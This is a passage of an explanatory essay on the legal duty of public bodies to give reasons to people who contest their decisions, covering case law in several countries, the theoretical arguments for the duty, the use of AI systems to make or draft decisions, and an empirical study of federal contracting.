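# Should AI systems owe reasons to the people who will contest their decisions?

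## What must a public body tell the person it has ruled against?

The duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to tell a person the grounds for a decision that affects them. Many legal systems place it on public bodies, which owe it even to people who intend to use the reasons against those bodies. The duty developed around human officials. Government agencies, courts, employers and companies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make, advise on or write up decisions about people. People disagree about whether those affected should get reasons on the same terms, and from whom.

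Suppose a woman with a back condition applies for a disability benefit and the agency refuses. The official might send a bare letter saying only that the agency has considered her application and she does not meet the criteria. Or the official might send a full letter stating the rule, that only people who cannot stand for more than ten minutes qualify, and the facts. The main fact is that a physiotherapist saw her in March and reported that she can stand for half an hour. The official would also explain that the agency did not accept her own doctor's estimate of five minutes because the doctor last examined her two years ago, before an operation on her spine.

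Both letters contain a statement of reasons, the text that is meant to fulfil the duty, but only the full letter gives her something to answer. She can reply that the operation failed, that her doctor saw her again in June, or that the official has misread the rule. She could use any of these points to contest the decision, that is, to ask someone to change or annul it by complaint, internal review, appeal or court action. A person who receives reasons and intends to use them this way is a hostile recipient, even if she is polite.

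The full letter also contains both an explanation and a justification. An explanation is an account of how or why the decision came about. Here, the official read two medical opinions and believed the more recent one. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or permitted under the rules that govern it. Here, someone who can stand for half an hour falls outside the ten-minute rule. In an honest letter, the explanation and the justification match. But an official who turned her down to meet a monthly quota could have written the same letter word for word, and its explanation would be false even though its justification was still sound.

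### When reasons are due

In the United States the duty is rooted in the Constitution, which bars government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The courts treat some benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on welfare in New York City objected that officials could stop their payments without letting them appear in person before whoever made the decision. The Supreme Court sided with them and called for reasons at two stages. Before the hearing, the recipient must get notice of the reasons for the proposed cut-off. After it, the official's decision may rest only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and to show that it does, the official should "state the reasons for his determination and indicate the evidence he relied on". The official need not write a full opinion or make formal findings of fact. The legal scholar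 Jerry Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, reads this second requirement as wholly instrumental, in that the Court wanted reasons as a check that the hearing had not been a sham.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court made the amount of procedure depend on a balancing test (Social Security Administration, *SSR 76-23c*, 1976). Eldridge had drawn a disability benefit since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition wrote to him that it proposed to stop the benefit because his diabetes was under control, his back movements were not severely limited, and his emotional problems no longer ruled out all the work he was qualified to do. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency ended the benefit anyway.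 Eldridge sued, demanding a hearing before the payments stopped, as in *Goldberg*.

The judges weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong result, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so the Court thought that a mistaken cut-off would usually do less harm than in *Goldberg*, although it accepted that a claimant could wait more than a year for a final decision after a hearing. The Court also relied on what the agency gave the claimant before stopping a benefit. He received its tentative view, the reasons for it, a summary of the main evidence and access to the whole file, so he could address the points that mattered. On that reasoning, a written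 statement serves some of the purposes of a hearing, and a government that wants to skip the hearing has all the more need to provide the statement.

Neither case gives everyone a right to reasons. Due process covers only certain interests and does not apply to general rules. Mashaw describes the American right as "parasitic" because it depends on some other right, or on what a court needs to review the decision. Congress has filled part of the gap by statute. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page sets out section 555(e), which requires an agency that denies a written application or other request to notify the person promptly and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement when it is affirming an earlier denial or when the denial is self-explanatory.

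English law places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. A journal article on BAILII, a free database of British and Irish law, calls this the accepted view and traces it to Lord Mustill's speech in the House of Lords in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993). In that case, four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged how the Home Secretary set the period they had to serve before being considered for release, and the judges nevertheless held that fairness entitled them to reasons. Courts have made similar exceptions elsewhere. *Reasons*, a set of case notes for students from Oxford University Press, describes a prison officer who could not go to an employment tribunal. An appeal board awarded him less than half of what a tribunal would have given, without explanation. The Court of Appeal required reasons because the board was acting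 like a court, its decisions could not be appealed, and nobody could tell whether its decision was lawful.

The general rule that public bodies need not give reasons now has so many exceptions that it is a poor guide to the law. Lady Simler reviewed the position in *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024), a decision of the Privy Council, which sits in London as the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries. The case depended on a Trinidadian statute that lets a person harmed by a decision ask for a statement of reasons, but she also surveyed the wider law. According to a summary by the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, she found that no duty to give reasons binds every decision-maker, but that courts have found many circumstances in which fairness requires them, and that the trend is towards requiring them more often. The test is often whether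 the person could make effective use of judicial review without reasons. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether the court would have decided the same way. If a body volunteers reasons it did not have to give, judges hold them to the same standard as reasons it owed.

Other jurisdictions differ more in their starting points than in their results. Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Mashaw quotes, lists "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" as part of a right to good administration, along with the right to be heard and the right to see one's own file. The article applies to the Union's own institutions and bodies, and the Charter has been binding since 2009. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), Australia's High Court declined to find a general duty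 in the common law and left the matter to legislation. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), Canada's Supreme Court told judges to begin with the decision-maker's written reasons, where the law requires them, and to ask whether the reasoning is coherent and fits the facts and the law.

In South Africa, the person must ask for reasons. The South African Department of Justice's *Reasons* explains that, under section 5 of the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, anyone whose rights an administrative decision has harmed can request written reasons within 90 days of learning of it. The administrator then has 90 days to reply, so someone who takes the full 90 days to ask may wait close to six months to find out why she lost.

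### How much is enough

The bare letter would probably be inadequate wherever there is a duty to give reasons. The South African Department of Justice tells administrators that repeating the relevant sections of the statute is not enough. They must give enough detail to explain why they made the decision, answer specific questions as far as possible, and write in a language the person understands, but they need not persuade the person that the decision was correct.

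English judges have bluntly criticised formulaic reasons. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) describes a 2007 case in which a London fire authority had dismissed several firefighters for using their positions for private gain. On appeal, a minister reduced the penalties "in the interests of justice", adding that dismissal was too harsh. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton called the phrase "wholly uninformative". It was already obvious from the reduced penalties that the minister thought dismissal too harsh, and the authority was entitled to know why.

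A longer letter can fail in the same way. *Explain yourself! The Court of Appeal considers the duty to give reasons* (Simm, 2016) describes a dispute over the redevelopment of Shepherd's Bush Market in London. The local council's plan to buy the site by compulsory order drew more than 200 objections. A planning inspector held a public inquiry and advised against the order because its guarantees and safeguards were inadequate. The minister confirmed it anyway and wrote that the safeguards were sufficient. The Court of Appeal found "bald assertions" instead of reasons. The judges accepted that the minister might have had perfectly good reasons, but nobody knew what they were.

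Simm draws a fairly modest standard from that judgment. The reader must be able to understand why the matter was decided as it was and what the official concluded on the main disputed issues. The reasons can be short and pass over minor points, but they must not leave substantial doubt about whether the official got the law wrong. Fuller reasons may be necessary when an official departs from a reasoned recommendation. A challenger must also show that the inadequate reasons caused her real prejudice.

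How much detail a public body must give depends on the dispute. Dobson cites *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, a Court of Appeal ruling on the reasons judges must give. Under that ruling, a judge may have little to add beyond saying which witness to believe when two remember an event differently. When experts disagree, the judge must engage with their analysis and explain the preference. Dobson notes that public bodies do not always have to meet that standard, but it is a useful guide to the disability claim. Two medical opinions conflict there, so the woman most needs the sentence about the doctor's out-of-date examination.

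The Canadian guide *Ensuring Procedural Fairness in Decision-Making*, from Ombudsman Saskatchewan, likewise tells officials who reject part of what a person has submitted to give clear reasons for rejecting it. It also proposes checking whether someone with no knowledge of the situation could follow the decision just by reading the reasons. This test is stricter than the English approach, in which judges reading a decision letter assume that the parties already know the issues. That assumption is reasonable for developers and market traders with lawyers, but much less safe for a person who filled in a benefit form alone.

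American courts focus on the logic of the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the federal road safety agency's repeal of a rule that new cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that drivers would detach the belts. The Court answered that, even if this was true, it was a reason to stop accepting the belts and keep the airbags, and the agency had not discussed an airbags-only rule at all. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its decision is normally arbitrary if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a view too implausible to attribute to its expertise. An official who accepted that the woman can stand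 for only five minutes, and then refused her under the ten-minute rule, would fail this test however long the letter. Courts will still uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

### Reasons that arrive late

Suppose the agency sends the bare letter, the woman sues, and the agency's lawyers then give the reasons the full letter would have contained. Courts distrust such after-the-fact reasons, which are written after the decision is made, often in response to a challenge.

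The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could, because it believed courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to deal in this way. The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such rule. The Commission's own experience of reorganisations might have given it a better ground, but a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the record shows the agency acted on. A higher court can affirm a lower court's right result despite a wrong reason, but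 it can't do the same for an agency, because Congress had given this decision to the Commission and a court that supplied a missing ground would be making the decision itself.

A public body's lawyers cannot supply its reasons later in court. In *State Farm*, lawyers defending the agency's decision raised several objections to compulsory airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the likely public reaction. The agency had not given any of these as its reasons, so the U.S. Supreme Court refused to accept counsel's "post hoc rationalizations."

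English law takes a similar position, though how strict it is depends on the circumstances. Dobson sets out the principles that Stanley Burnton drew in 2001 from *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* and other cases. Where a statute requires reasons as part of the notice of the decision, a court will accept later evidence of them only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases, it will be cautious and ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old, whether they were the reasons of everyone who took the decision, how long they took to appear, and whether someone may have composed them afterwards to support the decision. Courts are most sceptical of reasons that emerge after a lawsuit has started. They are more tolerant of reasons given in letters while both sides are still trying to clarify what the body decided, and of lay people who only occasionally sit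 on tribunals.

In the firefighters' case, the minister's side submitted an expanded set of reasons after the fire authority sued. By then a year had passed since the decisions, and no note of the original reasoning existed. The judge refused the new reasons because he could not be sure that they were the actual reasons, or all of the important ones, though he did not question the witness's honesty.

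A harder problem than delay arises when an official gives a reason promptly and in due form, but the reason is false. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided that the 2020 census should ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court compared that account with more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. They showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of any interest in voting rights. An aide who did not know why the Secretary wanted the question thought his job was to "find the best rationale" for it. Staff tried to get two other offices to request the question before the Secretary approached the Attorney General in person, and Commerce then helped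 to write the Justice Department's request. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back.

In the same opinion, however, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that judges ordinarily look only at the explanation the agency gave at the time, and that they may not reject it just because officials also had other motives. To get a court to look beyond that explanation, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale, and warned that opponents of any policy can easily allege pretext. An ordinary benefit claimant will almost never have 12,000 pages of documents to draw on, so a court will normally test only the agency's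 written reasons.

### What a successful challenge is worth

A person who proves that the reasons were inadequate usually wins a new decision by the same body. The court quashes (annuls) the first decision and sends the case back. In the firefighters' case the minister had to decide the appeals again, and in *State Farm* the road safety agency had to reconsider airbags.

The second decision can be the same as the first. After 1943 the Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered the managers' shares and ruled against them again. This time it relied on its own experience instead of court precedents, arguing that managers who buy stock while running a reorganisation have a conflict of interest even when they behave honestly. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947 and said the Commission's earlier legal error gave the managers no vested right to the outcome they wanted. The woman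 who sues over the bare letter may likewise receive a full explanation and the same refusal.

This matters less when a claimant can appeal on the merits as well as seek judicial review, because she may then get a new decision from someone else. In the American disability system that *Mathews* describes, she could ask the state agency to reconsider her case from scratch, then take it to an administrative law judge, and submit new evidence along the way. The reversal rates put to the Court ranged from 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 per cent overall. The Social Security statute also lets a federal court reverse a decision without sending it back to the agency. A deadline can also limit the government's chance to try again. The census ruling left it free to find a better reason, but the forms had to be printed, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

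Under section 5(3) of South Africa's 2000 Act, if an administrator fails to give adequate reasons for a decision, a reviewing court must presume that there was no good reason for it, unless someone proves otherwise. An agency that doesn't adequately explain a refusal therefore makes the refusal itself harder to defend.

### Three places for an AI system

All of this law assumes that a person made the decision and had reasons for it, whether or not they wrote them down. An AI system can be used at three points in the disability case, and the assumption fails in a different way at each.

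Software may read the application and the medical reports, apply the ten-minute rule and issue the refusal without an official opening the file. This is an automated decision, one that a machine makes with no meaningful human involvement. Some legislatures have given special rights to people subject to such decisions. Under the general law, the difficulty is identifying the grounds for the refusal. If programmers wrote the rule into the software, an engineer can point to the line of code that led to the refusal. But a system that learned its own patterns from thousands of past claims may have no step that corresponds to "the doctor's examination was out of date".

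The system may instead score the claim and advise refusal, and an official agrees and signs. This is an AI-assisted decision, meaning any decision that a human signs after an AI system has scored, recommended or drafted it. When a minister follows an inspector's recommendation, Simm notes, English courts can easily infer that the minister also adopted the inspector's reasoning. That inference works because the inspector wrote a reasoned report. A score of 31 out of 100 contains no reasoning to adopt, so the official has to find some, and may do so only after the score has determined the outcome.

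The third possibility is that the system drafts the letter. An official spends a few minutes on the file, decides to refuse, and has a language model write the reasons. The model produces the full letter, with the rule, the facts, the doctor's evidence and a sensible ground for preferring the physiotherapist. The official may never have thought about the date of the doctor's examination. Courts applying *Chenery* or *Ermakov* identify after-the-fact reasons mainly by their date and by who puts them forward. This letter goes out on the day of the decision and is in the record from the start, so a court would see nothing late about it. But the judge's worry in the firefighters' case, that the stated reasons might not have been the real ones, applies equally to a letter that software wrote an hour after the official decided, and the woman who receives it cannot tell whether its reasons were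 the official's.

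## Why give reasons to someone who will use them to fight the decision?

An official who sends the woman with the back condition a full refusal letter gives her material for her appeal. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Why?* (2006), which Mashaw takes as his starting point, that people give reasons to manage relationships, and that the relationship determines which reasons are acceptable. "My supervisor told me to" may satisfy the head of a bureau but not a parliamentary committee. Officials readily explain themselves to ministers, courts and superiors, who can punish them for a poor account, and to colleagues in other agencies, who can refuse to cooperate. The claimant has no such power and depends on the official, who could simply issue an order without explaining it.

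Writers on law, politics and philosophy have offered five main arguments for explaining the decision to her anyway. Only some of these arguments depend on whether she can and will contest it.

### Losers as inspectors

The monitoring argument starts from the needs of the legislature. Three American social scientists, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat the politicians who pass a law as an employer who cannot cheaply check on the staff. Applied to reasons, the argument runs as follows:

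1. Legislators want agencies to carry out the policy they enacted, but investigating agencies uses up their time.
2. People who lose by an agency's decision have a strong motive to look for mistakes in it.
3. They can find and report mistakes only if they know what the agency did and why.
4. Legislators should therefore make agencies tell them.

Political scientists call such complaints "fire alarms" and routine oversight "police patrols". Courts also have an interest in complaints, since they see only the cases that somebody brings.

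Complaints are most useful if they come early. McCubbins and colleagues imagine a legislature of three members in which two agree on a policy and the agency then carries out a different one. The agency's version becomes the starting point for any new bill, and the member who drafts bills may now find it easier to make a deal with the third member. Both members who made the original deal can end up worse off than they would have been under it, even though they saw exactly what the agency did. The remedy is to make agencies announce their plans, hear objections, and set out their evidence and their reasons for rejecting other findings before anything changes. The notice that Eldridge received before his disability benefit stopped similarly gave him a chance to object in advance.

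On this argument, a claimant's hostility is useful. A satisfied claimant has no reason to check when her doctor last examined her, but an angry one will check without being paid. Her anger also makes her unreliable. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that those who sound the alarm are by definition affected by the decision. They will complain about correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Giving claimants reasons helps because they can then make specific complaints. An overseer can check "you overlooked the June examination" against the file more easily than "you were unfair", which is hard to check.

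The argument also covers fewer people than it seems to. McCubbins and colleagues expect the monitoring to come from the groups a law is meant to help, and they expect politicians to "stack the deck" in those groups' favour. Those groups include disability claimants under a disability statute, but not a factory owner refused a pollution permit under a clean air act. Legislators who wanted clean air would have little reason to help him fight the refusal. Courts have a broader motive, because they are supposed to keep agencies within the law whoever complains. But monitoring gives no reason to explain a decision to someone who has no way to appeal, or who is too ill, poor or frightened to do so.

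### Writing for a reader who will check

Federal judges in the United States, and many civil servants, are almost impossible to dismiss, do not stand for election, and receive pay that barely depends on how well they work. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2021) collects three ways in which a duty to give reasons could still keep them from laziness and favouritism. Writing reasons may make an official reflect and consider other people's interests. It gives a reviewer something to examine and, if necessary, penalise. It also puts the official's reputation at stake.

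According to the discipline argument, an official who expects criticism will look for weak points in his reasoning and correct some of them before deciding. Suppose the official knows that the woman will attack his preference for the physiotherapist. He may check whether her doctor has seen her since the operation, find the June report, and grant the claim. The duty to give reasons would then have helped her even though she had no refusal to contest.

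Discipline thus depends on officials expecting a challenge, even if none comes. An official who cannot tell which claimants will appeal has to take care with all of them. If he learns that people without lawyers never appeal, the threat of review fades in their cases, and only the habit of reflection protects them. Stiglitz went on to test, on federal contracts, whether officials really decide differently.

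A hostile audience can also make people reason less well. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Elster (1995) compares two late eighteenth-century constitutional assemblies. The American delegates at Philadelphia met in secret, partly so that they could change their minds, and their records contain both hard bargaining and some exceptionally good discussion. The French deputies debated in public. They all spoke of the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions because radicals circulated lists in Paris naming deputies who had opposed them. Elster argues that publicity encourages stubbornness and grandstanding.

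The comparison is loose, because a benefits official faces no crowd and can deliberate in private before explaining the result in writing. But he too may choose the decision that is easiest to defend over the one he thinks is right. He may also fill the letter with standard paragraphs that a tribunal has already accepted, which protect him but tell the claimant very little.

### A reason covers more than one case

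The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a different argument in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, and *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer 2009) illustrates it with everyday examples. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who gives to a charity because it feeds starving children should expect a friend to ask for a donation to another charity that does the same. The donor may refuse because he sees a difference between the two charities or has run out of money, but he now has to explain why he is refusing.

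The argument is that a reason is almost always more general than the result it supports, and that giving a reason invites others to rely on it, much as making a promise does. So a person who gives a reason is committed to following it in later cases that it covers, unless something outweighs that commitment. If the official tells the woman that he preferred the physiotherapist because the physiotherapist's examination was more recent, then in later cases he should prefer the claimant's own doctor when that doctor's examination is more recent.

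American courts have both kept and abandoned such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements not to sell homes to people of certain races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a racist clause in a will, or a property owner who calls the police to remove a trespasser out of racial hatred, but the Court was unwilling to go that far. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled when the court was never prepared to follow its own reason. By contrast, Justice O'Connor wrote in *New York v. United States* (1992) that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme, and by 2009 Schauer saw no sign that the Court was retreating from that rule.

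The commitment arises whether or not the woman is hostile or appeals. But somebody has to remember the reason and hold the agency to it, and a hostile recipient is more likely than a friendly one to keep the letter. The person who benefits may well be the next claimant, but here the argument is weaker for agencies than for the courts Schauer describes. Courts publish their opinions, and lawyers search them. A refusal letter goes to one person, so the next claimant won't know about it unless a lawyer or advice centre has collected such letters.

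Schauer acknowledges that a court that gives a broad reason binds itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee. Partly to avoid this, some judges decide cases on the narrowest ground they can. The law also lets many decisions go unexplained. Trial judges rule on objections with a single word, juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and the U.S. Supreme Court does not explain why it declines to hear thousands of cases a year. An agency dealing with something new may likewise want room to change its mind. That is a fair argument for giving narrow reasons, but a poor one for giving none in a benefits office, which decides similar claims every day and should treat them alike.

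### What respect requires

The arguments so far value reasons for their effects. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner asks why people want to explain themselves even when it gains them nothing. He calls one answer Hobbesian: a good justification or excuse helps people escape blame and punishment. He calls the other Aristotelian: rational beings cannot help wanting their lives to make sense in terms of reasons.

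His main example concerns women in England in the early 1990s who had killed the men who abused them. Some could have pleaded diminished responsibility, which would have reduced murder to manslaughter. Campaigners wanted them to plead provocation instead, although it was harder to prove and led to the same verdict. Diminished responsibility would have attributed the killing to a disturbed mind, whereas provocation let a woman argue that she had good reason to be angry, and so present herself as a sane adult who could answer for what she did.

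Mashaw applies this to the person subject to the decision. People can act for reasons and judge the reasons of others. An official who coerces someone without giving reasons ignores that capacity and treats her as "a mere object of the law or political power". Since she is entitled to respect as an end in herself, the official owes her reasons, even if they do her no practical good.

Mashaw cannot reach that conclusion from Gardner's essay alone, because it explains why the official might want to give an account but not why the claimant has a right to one. Gardner even rejects the idea that people owe their explanations to a particular person. He thinks a good account is one that a person could give equally to judges, friends in the pub and strangers on the bus, and that trials are public because the defendant addresses the world at large. The claimant's right comes from a premise Mashaw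 adds from Kant, that people are ends in themselves. Gardner doubts that his Aristotelian argument applies to corporations, and an agency or a piece of software has no life of its own to make sense of. Mashaw's premise still applies in those cases, because the woman is an end in herself whoever or whatever refused her.

Respect would require a letter whether or not she contests the decision, and even if the law gave her no appeal. Her hostility does not weaken her claim either, because rational people look for flaws in arguments. In another paper, Gardner accepts that there are often weighty reasons to keep quiet, for instance that explaining may get one into deeper trouble. That may excuse a private person, but it is a poor excuse for an official, because the trouble is usually that somebody will discover a mistake and correct it.

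This argument requires the most honesty of the five. Giving the woman a plausible but false reason in the letter may keep her quiet, but it manages her reaction instead of treating her as someone who can judge the truth.

### What officials owe their opponents in a democracy

Mashaw's own thesis is that giving reasons helps make official power legitimate. The usual account bases that legitimacy on voters electing the legislature that gives agencies their powers, but he thinks this connection is very thin because statutes leave officials so much choice. "The statute made me do it" is an adequate explanation only where the statute left no alternative. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he argues that people accept the authority of bureaucracies because they believe officials know what they are doing, and that the only evidence of this is the explanations officials give. In a democracy, someone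 who disagrees with a decision can still accept it as legitimate if she can see it as a plausible attempt to serve a shared purpose, and she needs reasons to see that. In *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, Mashaw (2018) goes further and defends reasoned administration as truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures.

The American philosopher John Rawls defended a similar idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that because free people will always disagree about religion and how to live, those who use political power over others should justify it with "public reasons", which citizens with different beliefs could accept as free and equal people. An official may not rely on a doctrine that only her own side believes. Rawls applied this mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover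 a refused benefit claim.

The German philosopher Rainer Forst's theory applies more directly. In *The Right to Justification* (2007, in English 2012), he argued that every person has a basic moral right to a justification for the rules and actions that affect her. The justification must be reciprocal, meaning that nobody may claim a right they deny to others or simply assume that others share their interests. It must also be general, meaning that it leaves out nobody the rule or action affects. Supporters will accept almost any reason for a decision they like, so opponents' objections are a better test of a justification. But by Forst's standard, the agency only has to give the woman reasons she could not reasonably reject, even if she does reject them.

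On these views she is owed a justification even if she never asks for one. Critics reply that this is too much to expect of government. Mathews, in *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law* (2016), notes that when courts demand exhaustive justification, agencies can become slow to act, to everyone's loss. He proposes that judges aim only to prevent domination, meaning abusive or arbitrary interference with people's basic interests. Most decisions would need only to be reasonable. An agency would have to justify a decision more fully when the outcome was so harsh that the agency might have ignored the person's interests entirely. A disabled woman who has lost her income has a good case for a fuller justification, while a manufacturer unhappy about a labelling rule probably does not.

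### A servant of other rights

Mashaw complains that the American right to reasons is "parasitic", and he makes the same complaint about European Union law. Both systems rely almost entirely on the practical arguments. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), no statute or constitutional rule required the Secretary of Transportation to explain the route of a highway when he chose it. The U.S. Supreme Court still sent the case back for an inquiry into his grounds, with officials testifying in person if necessary, because a court cannot review a decision without knowing its basis.

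The European Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in *UNECTEF v Heylens* (1987), a case about a Belgian football trainer whose diploma the French authorities would not recognise. It said he needed reasons to defend his right to work in another member state, and to decide "whether there is any point" in going to court. Mashaw calls this approach "double instrumentalism", meaning that reasons serve the right to defend oneself, which in turn serves some further legal entitlement.

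It follows that someone without the further entitlement may have no right to reasons either. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to rehire a teacher after his one-year contract, without telling him why. The U.S. Supreme Court found that he had no legal claim to the job, so the constitutional guarantee of due process did not apply. People who want an agency to act against someone else also have few rights. A company facing a penalty can usually get a hearing or go to court, but neighbours harmed by its pollution generally have no right to a hearing if the agency does nothing, and courts rarely review that inaction. The law thus requires the least explanation where officials have the most discretion, an arrangement of which Mashaw writes that "few would choose Kafka or Ionesco as constitutional draftsmen".

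He proposes a standalone right to reasons. Courts would enforce part of it, leaving the rest to ombudsmen, auditors and codes of conduct. Traces of such a right already exist. The treaty then in force required the European Union's institutions to give reasons for general regulations, even though many of the people affected could not challenge them. The proposal's weakness is enforcement, since a teacher in Roth's position might have a right to reasons but only an ombudsman to complain to.

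### If the reasons come after the decision

Some of the strongest doubts about giving reasons come from the American legal realists, a group of lawyers and judges active in the first half of the twentieth century. As Schauer describes their view, a judge immediately sees the preferred outcome and only then looks for law to support it. They argued that legal materials are flexible enough to support most outcomes, and that people easily persuade themselves that reasons they found afterwards had guided them all along. If so, a duty to give reasons changes what officials write without changing their decisions. Stiglitz notes that some experiments in moral psychology support this view, as do studies showing how strongly politics predicts the votes of U.S. Supreme Court justices.

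The objection weakens the discipline argument most, since an official who has already decided will use the extra thought to defend the result. It also weakens the monitoring argument. If the real cause of the refusal was a monthly quota, the woman may prove that the agency misread her doctor's evidence, only to get a new decision from an official with the same quota. And if the letter misleads her, the agency has not shown her the respect she is owed.

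A false reason commits an official as firmly as a true one, so the argument from commitment still holds. The official with a quota who wrote that recent examinations count for more will find it awkward to prefer an older one next month. The argument from democratic legitimacy also partly holds, because Rawls and Forst ask whether a decision can be justified to the people it affects, whatever the official's motive.

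The realists also exaggerate how easy it is to find reasons for a result. Even judges who are not realists say that some judgments "will not write", meaning that they reached a result and then could not find a respectable argument for it. If such a judge changes the result, the need to give reasons has constrained the decision, even though the judge looked for them only after reaching a result.

Elster makes a similar point about people who argue in bad faith. ArgLab, a philosophy research group in Lisbon, quotes his remark that even purely self-interested speakers may have to "substitute the language of impartial argument for the language of self-interest". He calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". An official who wants to refuse a claimant out of dislike has to find a reason he can state openly. He has to grant the claim if there is no such reason, and if he finds one, he may have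 to apply it to people he likes as well.

How much giving reasons constrains a decision-maker depends on the rules. If the test is whether a claimant can stand for ten minutes, he needs evidence about how long she can stand. He can write almost anything if the rules let him act "in the interests of justice". Part of the constraint is also that justifying a bad decision takes work, but a language model can do that work in seconds.

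### The price of arming an opponent

Giving reasons takes time, and each reason gives the person contesting the decision something to attack. Stiglitz also worries that heavy requirements favour people who can afford specialist lawyers. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Roth*, gave the best-known answer: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". That is persuasive for a short letter to one person, because an official who has considered the claim properly already knows why he refused it.

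The argument for giving reasons is less persuasive once those reasons have to survive a legal challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In 1968 a federal appeals court warned against reading those words too literally, since judges needed to see how the agency had dealt with the major issues. Courts have since routinely sent rules back because the explanation was inadequate, and Mashaw himself accepts that their demands can seriously impede regulation. Much of the burden therefore comes from how strictly courts review the reasons, and judges could be less strict without depriving anyone of an explanation.

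Reasons can also prevent lawsuits. The European court noted in *Heylens* that a person who knows the grounds for a decision can conclude that a challenge is hopeless. Someone refused without reasons may have to sue just to learn why. Whether giving reasons prevents more lawsuits than it prompts will depend on the kind of decision and on how many of the refusals were sound.

For agencies with very large caseloads, Mashaw points to a compromise in the European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, a set of standards issued by the European Ombudsman. When a decision affects many people in a similar way, officials may send everyone the same standard reasons, but they must then give an individual explanation to anyone who asks. Most people who intend to contest the decision will ask for one.

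## Does having to give reasons change what officials decide?

The legal realists doubted that giving reasons changes decisions, and for most of the following century neither they nor their opponents had much evidence. American courts and agencies explain nearly every important decision, so researchers can seldom compare officials who owe reasons with officials who don't. Unexplained decisions are mostly minor ones, such as a trial judge's ruling on an objection, which make a poor comparison with final judgments. Stiglitz found a better comparison in government purchasing.

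### Contracts above and below $20 million

Since 1984, most federal agencies that want to award a contract without competitive bidding have had to publish a justification and get another official to approve it. Congress long exempted the 8(a) programme, which directs between $11 billion and $17 billion a year to small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people and groups, including Native American tribes. After complaints about the programme's growth and possible corruption, Congress ended the exemption for contracts above $20 million. From 16 March 2011, an official awarding such a contract without competition had to describe what the agency needed, cite the legal authority for skipping competition, and find that the price would be fair and the deal in the agency's best interest. Officials awarding smaller 8(a) contracts still didn't have to give reasons. The legal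 test for skipping competition didn't change for contracts of any size, so any change in officials' behaviour should come from the duty to justify.

Comparing large contracts before and after 2011 would not be enough, because budgets, administrations and the economy also changed. Stiglitz used a method called difference-in-differences, which treats the small contracts as a control group:

effect = (change in large contracts) − (change in small contracts)

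Suppose the share of large contracts that agencies opened to bidding rose by 40 percentage points, and the share of small ones by 10. The extra 30 points would be the estimated effect of the new duty. That estimate depends on the assumption that both shares would have moved in parallel without the duty. Stiglitz tested the assumption by repeating the comparison as if the rule had begun a year earlier. The test showed little or no effect, as expected if the two groups were on similar paths.

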